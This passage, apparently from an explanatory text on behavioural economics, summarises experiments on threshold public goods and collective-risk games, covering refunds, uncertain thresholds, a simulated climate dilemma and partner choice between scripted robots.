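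Rauchdobler and colleagues (2010) asked the same people what they would contribute at several thresholds, again set as sums of money. With no refund, the success rate fell from 75 per cent at the lowest threshold to 17 per cent at the highest. When players got half their money back, it fell from 73 to 27 per cent. With a full refund, groups succeeded 55 per cent of the time at the highest threshold. Refunds therefore helped most when the threshold was hard to reach, and at the highest threshold a half refund raised the success rate about a quarter as much as a full one.

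Refunding contributions when a group misses the threshold doesn't help if players have little risk of losing their money. Coats and colleagues (2009) found that refunds helped players who contributed at the same time but not those who contributed in turn. Cartwright and Stepanova (2015) found that groups without refunds did as well as groups with them when the threshold was small compared with the players' money.

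Most of these groups had three to ten members, but Rose and colleagues (2002) ran a game in a class of 100 students. At least 40 had to pay, and everyone got their money back if fewer did. For 60 of the students the good was worth no more than the payment, so only 40 stood to gain by paying. The class got the good because 47 students paid, including at least seven who had nothing to gain. The rules returned part of any surplus to the whole class, which made an unnecessary payment less wasteful but still not profitable. This was a single trial, so it shows only that a large group can succeed under a high minimum.

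### Thresholds that players do not know

Uncertainty about the threshold should encourage contributions to cheap projects and discourage them for expensive ones. McBride (2003) reports an earlier experiment in which the effect depended on the average threshold instead. More uncertainty could increase contributions when the average was low, and reduced them when it was high.

The two patterns are compatible because widening the range of possible thresholds around a high average adds some that the group could hardly reach, while around a low average the added thresholds are still within reach.

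In a preregistered experiment, Stangenberg and Xu let players of a threshold game gather information before deciding. Cooperation improved when players could see that others had been gathering information, in addition to seeing what they had learned. Players may infer that a neighbour who takes the trouble to gather information is interested in contributing.

### Groups that lose their money if they fail

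*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on collective risk. Each student in a group of six received 40 euros and could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they all lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. The threshold was a sum of money rather than a number of contributors, and the six could reach it if each gave 20 euros.

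| Risk of losing everything | Expected money if nobody gives | Money if each gives 20 euros | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the groups were better off missing the target, so their failure was sensible. At 50 per cent, reaching and missing the target were worth the same on average, and almost every group missed it. Reaching the target was clearly better only at 90 per cent, and even then half of the groups missed it, most of them narrowly.

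A higher risk thus increased contributions, as Santos and Pacheco's model of the game predicts, but the model does not explain the narrow failures because its players decide only once whether to contribute. In the experiment, the students could see the account fall behind over ten rounds and could have made up the difference, but each would have had to give more than a fair share to compensate for somebody else. The prospect of losing almost everything evidently did not persuade all of them to do that.

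### Choosing an artificial partner

People who can choose their partners can also deal with free riders by avoiding them. In *Outcome-based Partner Selection in Collective Risk Dilemmas*, Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) studied when people do this, using robots as partners because a robot's behaviour can be fixed in advance. Seventy people each formed an imaginary band with two robots and recorded five albums. In every round, a player could invest in musical skill, which improved the albums, or in self-promotion, which earned the player more if an album succeeded.

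An album succeeded if the total on the dice that the band's members had invested in music beat a market value, also set by dice. The threshold was a total, and nobody knew it exactly in advance. One robot always invested in music and the other always in itself. Unknown to the players, Santos and colleagues had fixed the dice so that half of the bands succeeded in the end and half failed. Afterwards, the researchers asked each person which robot they would choose for another game.

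| Result of the game | Chose the contributing robot | Chose the free-riding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21 | 14 |
| Failure | 34 | 1 |

After a failure, almost all players preferred the contributor to the free rider. After a success, the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance, although the free rider had behaved the same way. The players seem to have judged the robots more by the result than by their actions. The choice was hypothetical, and the robots followed fixed rules without learning or responding to the players.

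Santos and colleagues then asked whether it could make sense to avoid free riders only after a failure. They modelled a population in which groups succeed if at least m members contribute. Some individuals always contribute and play with anyone, and others always free ride. Strict contributors refuse to play in a group with free riders, while outcome-based contributors refuse only if their previous group failed.

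Outcome-based contributors were the most common type under a wide range of conditions. They did better than strict contributors when the threshold was high and the cost of contributing was low. In the running public goods example with m = 4, four contributors who accept one free rider earn 0.6 each. If they refuse to play, they earn nothing until they find a fifth contributor. With two free riders, the project fails and each of the three contributors loses 1, which prompts an outcome-based contributor to become more selective.
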